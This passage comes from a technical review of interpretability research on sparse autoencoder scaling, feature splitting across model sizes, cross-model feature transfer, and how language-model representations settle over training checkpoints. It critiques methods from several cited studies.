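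In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show why a larger dictionary can have a lower error without having found more features. They first consider features that are either present or absent, where the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α). Each feature needs only one latent, so the best dictionary of *N* latents covers the *N* most common features. The loss from the features it leaves out is proportional to *N* to the power −α, which is a scaling law.

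Some features are continuous, however. GPT-2's representations of the days of the week, for instance, lie roughly on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on points from a circle, additional latents divided it into shorter arcs. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents, even though the circle was a single feature.

Suppose that *n* latents reduce the loss on a continuous feature to *n* to the power −β. To minimise the total loss, a dictionary should then divide its latents among the features according to

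$$n_i\propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, the most common features take up most of the latents, and the number found grows only as *N* to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The loss follows a power law in both cases, so we can't determine which one applies from a smooth scaling law.

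Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way, but their evidence mostly suggests not. Latents kept accumulating when all the points lay at the same distance from the centre. But when the strength of the feature also varied, which the researchers consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Latents that divide up a continuous feature should also point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but few latents in the Gemma dictionaries did.

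Their estimate of α is less convincing. In two Gemma dictionaries, the frequency of a latent fell with its rank to the power −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their own formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative. That would put the dictionaries in the harmless case, if latent frequencies reflect feature frequencies at all.

### Whether general latents come back

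Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries are more stable than this suggests. They assume that a model builds every representation from a few directions in one fixed set, which they call atoms. Under some further conditions, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones if it has the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible loss. A larger dictionary should keep these atoms and add rarer ones. General latents that disappear at medium sizes should return at larger sizes, alongside the narrower latents that replaced them.

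The test used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. This is consistent with the finding that larger dictionaries contain many new latents, because 70% of 4,096 is only about 2% of 131,072.

In some cases, a split in a larger dictionary separates concepts that the smaller dictionary had merged into one latent, rather than dividing a general feature. For example, one latent in the smaller dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

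The evidence that general latents return is weaker. A latent for words beginning with *a* became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. But Peng and colleagues had also raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. The latent may therefore have recovered because more latents could be active, not because the dictionary was larger. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active latents, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption increases with sparsity.

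Loosening the limit may reduce agreement across seeds, since Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with more active latents agreed less. It is also unclear whether the 70% figure would hold for the residual stream of an ordinary language model, where each token has its own vector.

### What splitting shows about the model

When a latent splits and the reconstruction improves, the model's activations must contain the distinction between the new latents. Separate latents for base64 digits and letters couldn't improve the reconstruction if the model represented digits and letters identically. The distinction was already in the activations, but the smaller dictionary left it out. A split that only reduces the number of active latents doesn't show that such a distinction exists, because a dictionary can use one latent for "blue square" instead of one for "blue" and one for "square" even if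 the model has no separate feature for blue squares.

The loss of a general latent is no evidence that the model lacks the general feature. Researchers need to test for the feature with methods that don't depend on one latent, such as the probe and the removal experiment for "short".

These limits also apply to comparisons between models. If one latent from a small model corresponds to three from a large one, the large model may make finer distinctions, or its dictionary may have had more latents available or a tighter limit on how many could be active. Using the same settings for both dictionaries doesn't fully solve this, because the same number of latents may cover a smaller share of the larger model's features. A comparison also needs a baseline from two dictionaries trained on the same model. If those share only 42% of their latents, a 42% overlap between two models gives no reason to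 think their features differ.

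## Features followed from smaller to larger models

Before sparse autoencoders became the standard tool, researchers often looked for features in single neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues followed more than 100 features through seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using an early release of the suite that EleutherAI has since updated. Their study is now mostly of historical interest, but they named the patterns that researchers now look for with sparse autoencoders.

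### Neurons in seven Pythia models

Each feature was a yes-or-no property of the text, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a token is a verb. For every layer, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations of the layer's neurons. A *k*-sparse probe may use at most *k* neurons. The researchers began with 256, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this down to a single neuron. They scored each probe on held-out text with

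$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. If one neuron scores about as well as 256, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for the feature.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. The trend was clearest for programming languages and for facts about people, such as a person's occupation. Some of these features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

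Gurnee and colleagues conjecture that splitting explains this last result. For example, they suggest that a small model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and people shouting online. They do not report finding those neurons.

If the conjecture is right, splitting should make a feature look less concentrated in the larger model's probe scores. Suppose the three kinds are equally common and each neuron in the larger model detects its own kind perfectly. The small model's neuron has an F1 of 1. The best single neuron in the larger model has a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.5, and a probe needs three neurons to reach an F1 of 1.

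Superposition can produce the same drop, because a neuron that also fires on unrelated text detects the feature poorly until the probe adds other neurons to correct for this. Precision and recall help separate the two cases. A neuron for a narrower feature has high precision and low recall, while a neuron that also fires on other things has low precision. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest checking which neurons fire together. Neurons that hold a feature in superposition should fire together, but if several neurons each represent a type of athlete, only one should fire on any given athlete.

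Single neurons also matter less in larger models. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the 70M model's loss on French text by 8%, but doing the same in the 6.9B model raised it by only 0.2%. The 70M model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9B model about 524,000, so the larger model can use many more neurons to process French. The probe also has more neurons to choose from in the larger model, which makes a good match more likely even if both models store features in the same way.

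A feature can also gain its own neuron in a larger model without being new, because the smaller model may already encode it as a direction across many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured where models store features more than which features they have.

### Matching latents by when they fire

Dictionaries avoid this dependence on single neurons, but latent 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore match latents by their activations. They run the same text through two models with the same tokenizer, record every latent's activation on every token, and pair each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

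A latent's best match may still be a bad one, so the pairs are filtered. One filter drops latents that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers. Another keeps a pair only if the two latents share a word among their five strongest activations. A third removes cases where several latents are matched to the same partner. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remain.

Because the matching uses only activations, Lan and colleagues can then test whether the directions of the matched latents are arranged similarly in the two models. In this comparison, the rows of the two matrices are latents instead of inputs. They use two measures, RSA and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each matrix, finds weighted sums of columns that correlate as strongly as possible between the two, and averages those correlations. As a baseline,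 they recompute the scores with the pairing shuffled.

| Comparison | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| The same Gemma-2 layers, random pairing | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The matched latents of the 2B and 9B models are far more similar than chance would predict. Their RSA score is low in absolute terms, but even two versions of a single model reach only 0.25 with this method. Middle layers matched best, both in this pair and between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and the first layer never matched significantly.

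Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents with related meanings. The table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70M against layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for two Gemma models of about the same size.

| Group | Pythia-70M and 160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
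| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Random pairing within a group gave scores between 0.05 and 0.17, with higher scores for smaller groups. Every group scored significantly above this baseline except countries in the Gemma models (*p* = 0.07). Emotions scored highest in one comparison, where people and roles tied for last. In the other, people and roles scored highest and emotions came second. Most groups had only 21 to 51 latents, so the order probably means little.

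The filters make these scores hard to interpret as a measure of how much two models share. Lan and colleagues computed them only on the minority of latents that had already passed a test of agreement. A single filter can also change the result. For example, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 for layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M.

As a control, they compared two dictionaries for the same model, Pythia-70M, that differed only in random seed. The average score between matching layers was 0.376. These dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the ones in the main comparison, so the figure is not a direct baseline for it. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two dictionaries with different seeds scored 0.94. A low score between two models may therefore come from poor dictionaries. Dictionaries for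 a Pythia-70M with random weights barely matched those for the trained model, so high scores are not simply a result of the method.

The method is also poorly suited to finding splits. If three latents in the larger model together represent what one latent in the smaller model represents, the method should match all three to that latent, and the filter removes them. Lan and colleagues regard such cases as noise and did not test for splitting.

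The correlations alone would not reveal a split either. Suppose a latent fires on 3% of tokens and three narrower latents divide those tokens equally. If each latent is simply on or off, the correlation between the general latent and one of the narrower ones is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.97}{0.03\times0.99}}\approx0.57$$

which could just as well be a mediocre match between two latents with overlapping meanings.

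### Moving a dictionary from a small model to a large one

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, avoid matching altogether by translating one model's residual stream into the other's. They used three pairs of models: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each pair they chose a layer in the smaller model and the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA score. They then trained two affine maps (linear maps plus a fixed shift), one upward and one downward:

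$$T_\uparrow(a)=aP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow,\qquad T_\downarrow(h)=hP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$$

Here *a* and *h* are the small and the large model's activations on the same token, written as rows. Apart from averaging over coordinates, the training loss is

$$\lVert T_\uparrow(a)-h\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow(h)-a\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a))-a\rVert^2+\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h))-h\rVert^2$$

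The first two terms make each map predict one model's activations from the other's. The last two make the maps undo each other as far as possible. The maps may stretch the space unevenly, unlike the rotations that Murphy and Brostow fitted between model families.

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in the other. They also sent activations through both maps and back into the original model.

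| Prediction loss | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Starts in the small model, ends in the large one | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Small model, after a trip up and back down | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large model, after a trip down and back up | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

The small model's activations change little when they are mapped into the large model's space and back. The large model's activations lose more information, because some of it doesn't fit into the small model's narrower space. Chen and colleagues describe the losses of the combined models as close to those of the originals. This is fair for GPT-2 but understates the difference for Gemma, whose loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, which means that the average probability (geometric mean) of the correct next token is about 2.5 times lower.

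The maps can also carry a whole dictionary. An activation from the large model goes down, the small model's dictionary encodes and rebuilds it, and the result goes back up. If *W*ₑ and *b*ₑ are the encoder's weights and offset, *W*_d and *b*_d are the decoder's, and σ is the activation function, the three steps combine into

$$\hat h=\sigma\big(h\,[P_\downarrow W_e]+[b_\downarrow W_e+b_e]\big)\,[W_dP_\uparrow]+[b_dP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow]$$

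This has the form of an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the large model, with new weights and offsets in the brackets. Every latent keeps its number, so the latents correspond exactly by construction.

Without further training, the transferred dictionaries were much worse than the originals. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 17% to 52% for Pythia, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. Part of the reason is that the transferred directions span at most as many dimensions as the small model has, which for Pythia is 512 of the larger model's 768, so they cannot capture anything that the larger model encodes in the remaining dimensions.

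A transferred dictionary can miss feature splitting. Suppose the large model copies the small model's two coordinates and adds a third that separates two kinds of base64 text. If the downward map drops the third coordinate, every transferred latent responds identically to both kinds. The dictionary would show no split, even though the larger model makes a distinction that the smaller one doesn't.

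### The saving in training cost

A transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, dictionaries started from transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than those started from random weights. This saving accounts for the computation used to train the maps, which is relatively small unless the dictionary is small.

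This saving does not account for the computation used to train the small model's dictionary. The researchers estimate that a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for Pythia-70M and 12 × 10¹⁶ for Pythia-160M. Halving the second run saves less computation than the first run uses, so the method saves computation only for someone who needs both dictionaries or already has the smaller one. The fitted error curves also fall slightly more slowly with added computation when training starts from a transferred dictionary, which suggests that the advantage shrinks as training goes on.

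Latents that started from the smaller model's directions ended training closer to where they started than latents that started from random directions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the transfer puts latents near their final positions. But Paulo and Belrose showed, using different random seeds, that the result of training a dictionary also depends on its starting weights. Some transferred latents may have stayed near their starting directions because those were good enough, and a dictionary trained from scratch might never have found them.

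### Which features transfer well

Probes transferred well between the two Pythia models. A linear probe trained on the 70M model's residual stream was about as accurate on activations mapped down from the 160M model as a probe trained directly on the 160M model. Without retraining, probes that used a few transferred latents also beat random ones on most of eight classification tasks, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same latents almost closed the gap, so the latents still carried the information and only the probe's weights needed to change.

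Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's output when added to its activations. For each of 20 European languages, they computed the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text. They used this difference as a steering vector to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in that language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for six of the languages.

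| Language | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

Vectors for languages that are common on the web transferred better. The maps were trained only on web text, most of it English, so they had little data on how the two models represent Czech. The failures may reflect the maps' training data more than a difference between the models. The 9B model's own vector is also not a reliable upper limit for the imported one. For French, the model's own vector worked in 9% of cases and the imported one in 69%. The imported vector also did better for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese.

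To compare structural and semantic features, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the structure but replacing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it fired on the original and all five rewrites, and semantic otherwise. A latent for the last comma in a list would be structural, while one for food would be semantic.

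They scored the transfer of latent *i* by

$$r_i=\mathrm{corr}_t\big(f_i(t)\,v_i(t),\ f_i'(t)\,v_i'(t)\big)$$

where *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the latent's activation on token *t* and *v*ᵢ(*t*) is how much its direction raises the score of the token that actually comes next. The primes mark the same quantities after transfer. A high score means that the latent contributes to the same predictions in both models.

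In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use most of its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings and otherwise process language much as a smaller model does. This would be a form of splitting, and the transfer results are the most direct evidence of splitting among these experiments.

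Frequency is another possible explanation. A latent that fires somewhere in 90% of sentences has a 53% chance of firing in all six versions even if it does not depend on their structure, whereas one that fires in 30% of sentences has less than a 0.1% chance. The structural group therefore contains mostly common latents. The maps minimise average squared error, so they should also fit common features best. Rare latents might transfer badly for this reason alone, as the steering vectors for rare languages did.

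A few latents kept a specific function after transfer. Two latents in GPT-2 Small had long direction vectors pointing mostly in directions where the unembedding has little effect, which is typical of features that adjust how confident a prediction is. Both kept this property in GPT-2 Medium. Another latent made an attention head attend to the first token, as heads often do when they are inactive, and it had the same effect in GPT-2 Medium. It also had the opposite effect on a different head in the larger model, so a transferred feature can take on an additional role.

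### One dictionary for four models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, train a single dictionary for several models from the start. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all share the same 32,768 latents. For models with different tokenizers, the researchers find points where the tokens so far cover the same text. They then scale each model's latent activations to equal total size, add them up across models, and keep the 128 latents with the largest sums. In half of the training steps, they select the latents using only one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. The loss measures how well the latents reconstruct each model's activations from its own encoding and from every other model's.

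The four models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. To see which models use a latent, Ognev and colleagues selected latents based on one model's activations at a time, on 100,000 tokens. They counted a latent as used by a model if it was selected on at least 0.1% of those tokens.

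| Models that use the latent | Latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 | 32.9% |
| Two or three | 1,650 | 5.0% |
| One | 1,144 | 3.5% |
| None at this threshold | 19,190 | 58.6% |

About a third of the dictionary's latents are therefore shared by all four models. Of the latents that at least one model uses this often, 79% are shared by all four. The last row is mostly latents that rarely fire, since the average latent fires on only 0.39% of tokens.

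The number of latents specific to one model is less certain. Of 1,397 that seemed specific in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 305 still did in the larger sample. Ognev and colleagues also examined how strongly each encoder responds, before any selection, to 66 specific latents with little or no measurable correlation between models. Only 24 responded in just one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

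Training pushed the dictionary toward shared features, so these shares do not measure how many features the models would have in common if their dictionaries were trained separately. In an earlier configuration, the correlation between models' activations of the same latent fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when the researchers removed the requirement to rebuild one model from another's encoding. Much of the agreement remained, but the latents were still chosen jointly across the models.

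Separately trained dictionaries give a more independent comparison. When Ognev and colleagues matched latents across models by correlation, the median best-match correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds. The gap suggests that the models' features differ to some extent beyond the randomness of dictionary training, although the baseline comes from only one pair of dictionaries. Shared latents may also function differently in each model, since scores for how well a latent reflects its input and affects the output correlated at only about 0.5 between models.

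All four models have between about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shared third depends on size. The researchers later attached three other models to the frozen dictionary, using new encoders and decoders, and it reconstructed those models' representations about as well as their own dictionaries did. These three models have between about 1 and 2 billion parameters, so they don't extend the size range much.

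### How the dictionary can create or hide a split

A dictionary of fixed size can show or hide feature splitting in a wider model because of the dictionary itself, rather than a change in the model's features. Suppose a small and a large model both distinguish French nouns from French verbs, and each has a dictionary of ten latents. In the small model, eight other features reduce the reconstruction error more, which leaves two latents for French, one for nouns and one for verbs. In the large model, nine other features do so, which leaves only one latent for French. Someone comparing the two dictionaries could conclude that the noun and verb features had merged as the model grew, although the representation of French had not changed.

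The limit on active latents can produce the opposite error, making the large model appear to have split a feature that both models encode in the same way. Suppose both dictionaries allow 32 latents per token, and a typical token has 30 active features in the small model and 50 in the large one. The large model's dictionary can then reduce its reconstruction error by using one latent for "French noun" instead of separate latents for "French" and "noun".

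A test of feature splitting should therefore compare models from one family at the same relative depth, and repeat the comparison over a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. It also needs several random seeds for both the dictionaries and the models, because two models of the same size may have different features, and only differences beyond that can be due to size. The table shows how far each approach meets these conditions.

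| | Neuron probes | Matched latents | Affine transfer | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes compared | seven Pythia sizes | pairs, including Pythia-70M and 160M, Gemma-2 2B and 9B | three pairs | all about 1 to 2 billion parameters |
| Dictionary size | no dictionary | equal in the main Pythia and Gemma comparisons; varied for Pythia | same dictionary transferred; varied in the cost experiments | one shared dictionary |
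| Sparsity | probe size varied from 1 to 256 neurons | not tested as a cause | carried over with the dictionary | same limit for all models |
| Relative depth | best layer for each model | all pairs of layers | most similar layer, at 50% and 33% depth in Pythia | about 85%, with a check at half depth |
| Different dictionary seeds | no dictionary | compared on small models | not compared | compared on one model |
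| Different model seeds | no | no | no | no |

None of the four studies meets all of these conditions. Lan and colleagues use the widest set of controls, but they discard the matches in which a split would appear. Their finding of no clear trend in similarity with dictionary size doesn't show whether splitting occurs, because the remaining matched pairs can stay just as similar when a latent splits. The PolyPythias models would provide the missing model seeds for sizes up to 410 million parameters.

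Probes could test for a split more directly. If the large model's dictionary has separate latents for base64 letters and digits, researchers can train probes to distinguish letters from digits in both models' activations and compare their accuracy at each model's best layer. If the probes are equally accurate, the small model already represented the distinction and only the dictionary changed. A clear improvement with model size would be evidence that the distinction became sharper.

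None of the four studies clearly shows features merging as models grow. Merging would mean that two features the small model separates become one in the larger model. Gurnee and colleagues observed features that needed several neurons in a small model and only one in a larger model, but this is a change in where a single feature is stored. In the matching experiments, several latents from the smaller model were sometimes matched to the same latent in the larger one. This could happen because features merged, or because the smaller model's latents had no true counterpart and were matched to the nearest candidate. Lan and colleagues removed these cases without trying to distinguish between the two explanations.

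## When a model's representations settle: checkpoints compared with the final model

To find out when in training a model's representations take their final form, researchers compare the checkpoints of a run with its last checkpoint. They give every checkpoint the same text and compute a similarity for each layer at each step *t*, such as CKA(*X*ₜ, *X*_T), where *X*ₜ holds the layer's activations at step *t* and *X*_T those at the last step. A layer has settled once this score is high and stays high.

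### What the comparison can show

The score always ends at 1, because the last comparison is between the final checkpoint and itself. It also rises towards the end because most training runs lower the learning rate over time, so the weights move less and less, which has little to do with what the model learns. For example, if the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, the first fifth of training accounts for about 35% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last fifth for only about 5%.

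A high learning rate can also make a layer look less settled than it is. Suppose a layer's activations are the sum of a part that already has its final form and a fluctuation caused by the latest large updates. The fluctuation is unrelated to the final part, is spread over the same directions in the same proportions, and has *r* times the variance. If the fluctuation has died down by the end of training, then with many inputs

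$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_t,X_T)\approx\frac{1}{1+r}$$

The score is 0.5 for *r* = 1 and 0.8 for *r* = ¼, although the model has nothing left to learn in either case. Two checkpoints from the period of high learning rate would score 1/(1 + *r*)² with each other, however far apart they were in training, so comparing them directly could distinguish fluctuation from gradual change.

These fluctuations seem to affect performance. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave about the same performance as lowering the learning rate faster. Averaging adds no training, so the improvement presumably comes from cancelling fluctuations.

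Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, observed a similar effect in the representations of OLMo-2-1B. They ran 358 example uses of English words through its checkpoints and recorded how the resulting vectors join into clusters as the distance allowed between neighbours grows. During the main stage of training, this structure varied inconsistently between checkpoints. The developers ran a later stage three times, each time lowering the learning rate to zero. The structures differed while the rate was high and converged as it fell. The method does not track which word is which, so it would not detect two words trading places. Ashoff and Rodu also compared the three runs with common reference points instead of with each other.

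A layer may settle into a form that no other run shares. For example, if a token never occurs in the training text, its input vector receives no gradient and keeps its random starting direction, so it matches its final direction from step 0. In a run with a different random seed, the same token would have an unrelated vector.

### Early and late layers in five Pythia models

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) compared checkpoints with the final model for five Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Using the last batch of the training data as input, they recorded what each layer's attention heads and feed-forward network added to the residual stream, not the stream itself.

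After 20% of training, or about step 29,000, the 2.8B model had an average CKA with its final checkpoint of 0.8 for the feed-forward updates and 0.7 for the attention updates. In the 70M and 160M models, the average was around 0.5. The larger models also approached their final state more smoothly. In every model the early layers settled before the late ones, and the larger models had higher averages because more of their late layers settled early.

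The falling learning rate doesn't explain the 2.8B model's high scores. Pythia uses a cosine schedule, so after 20% of training the rate is still about 90% of its peak, and more than 60% of the summed learning rate is still to come. The model's representations could have changed a lot after this point, but they kept much of the same geometry.

The effect of model size is less certain, because the smaller models also had higher learning rates. In the fluctuation example, *r* = 1 gives the same scores as the small models, and *r* = ¼ gives the same scores as the large model's feed-forward updates. The small models might therefore have been just as close to their final form as the large one, but with larger fluctuations. Training all the models at the same learning rate would test this.

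The order in which layers settle is more reliable, since all layers of a model have the same learning rate. Still, early layers may score highly partly because every checkpoint receives the same tokens, as in the 2023 comparison of Pythia sizes. Representations can also be similar without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.86 between untrained language models, compared with 0.61 between trained ones. A score of 0.5 with the final checkpoint is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the untrained model scores against that same checkpoint.

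### Effective rank and its link to stability

Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weight matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream. Such a matrix may stretch its inputs strongly along a few directions and hardly at all along others. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure these stretches, and the effective rank converts them into a number of dimensions:

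$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6, because most of the stretching is along one direction. To compare matrices of different sizes, the researchers divide the effective rank by the number of dimensions available and call the result the proportional effective rank. It is 1 in the first example and 0.64 in the second.

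The matrices in the larger Pythia models had a slightly higher proportional effective rank, which stabilised early. In the smaller models it kept falling throughout training, especially in late layers. The researchers tested whether layers with high effective rank also settled early. They counted a layer as settling early if its CKA with the final checkpoint reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, and as high-rank if its proportional effective rank was at least 0.95 at the end of training. For gradients, the high-rank threshold was 90% of the highest value in any layer. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the two yes-or-no labels, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

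| Rank measured on | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Attention gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward weights | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Feed-forward gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The link between high rank and early settling is strong for attention and weak for the feed-forward weights of all but the smallest model. The perfect scores for the 70M model come from only six layers. Even if three of them settled early and three were high-rank, the labels would match perfectly by chance in one case out of 20. Depth, or another property that changes with it, could also explain the link, since late layers settle later and, in small models, tend to lose rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the relationship as purely correlational and suggest raising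 the rank directly to see whether layers settle sooner.

*Investigating ReLoRA* (Weiss, Africa and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the same researchers, tested a training method that mostly lowered the proportional effective rank instead of raising it. ReLoRA learns low-rank changes to the weights and merges them into the model at intervals, here every 2,000 steps. The team trained models of about 11 million and 65 million parameters, both with ReLoRA and in the ordinary way. The larger ReLoRA model performed clearly worse than its ordinary counterpart. But the researchers did not measure how quickly the layers reached their final form, so the experiment doesn't test the proposed link. The proportional effective rank stayed flat in the models trained in the ordinary way, so not all small models show the decline seen in small Pythia models, though these models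 were trained on only 42 billion tokens and a decline might have come later.

### Three phases in the number of dimensions

Effective rank can also describe a checkpoint's activations, without comparing them with those of the final checkpoint. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran checkpoints on 15,000 passages of web text and took the last layer's vector at each passage's last token. Their measure, RankMe, uses the same entropy formula, but *p* is now the share of the total variance along each principal direction. RankMe isn't comparable with the effective rank of weights, because variances are proportional to the squares of singular values. If the activations had singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the variances would be in the ratio 49 : 1 : 1 : 1, and RankMe would be only 1.3.

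They found that the number of dimensions rises and falls during training, even though the loss falls almost steadily:

- In the first phase, which coincides with the initial rise of the learning rate, the representations collapse onto a few directions. At step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B still produces repetitive text that hardly depends on the prompt.
- In the second phase, which they call "entropy-seeking", RankMe grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions increasingly match how often short sequences of words occur in the training text.
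- In the third phase, called "compression-seeking", RankMe falls again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, comes in this phase.

The sequence appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo-2. It appeared in the intermediate layers as well as at the output. OLMo-2-7B, which trained on far more text, may go through further rounds of expansion and compression.

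Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model trained to assign inputs to classes. The model first separates the common classes and then expands along several directions. When it starts to separate the rare classes, it reuses directions it already has, and the strongest grows fastest. Compression in this sense can happen while variance grows along every direction. If the variances along two directions grow from 2 and 1 to 9 and 2, RankMe falls from 1.89 to 1.61. The third phase, compression, disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had about as many dimensions as classes. Language models meet both conditions for compression, since some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the model's width.

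Two results suggest that the falling learning rate doesn't cause the compression. The equations for the small model produce compression with a constant learning rate. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that models whose learning rate ended at a higher value had a lower effective rank in the last layer. If the same relationship holds within a run, lowering the rate should raise the effective rank. The learning rate's role in the first phase is harder to isolate, because the two change together.

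The training runs share these phases, but the similarity is only in how many dimensions their representations use. Two models could both expand from 20 effective dimensions to 50 and encode different properties in them. RankMe doesn't identify the directions, so the shared phases can't be used to tell whether separate runs arrange inputs alike.

A layer can have a high CKA with the final checkpoint while the directions that a task depends on are still changing, because CKA gives the most weight to directions with large variance. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested how much Pythia-1B depends on its highest-variance directions for SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.23 when they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, but it was 0.85 when they removed only those ten.

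### Word vectors in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B

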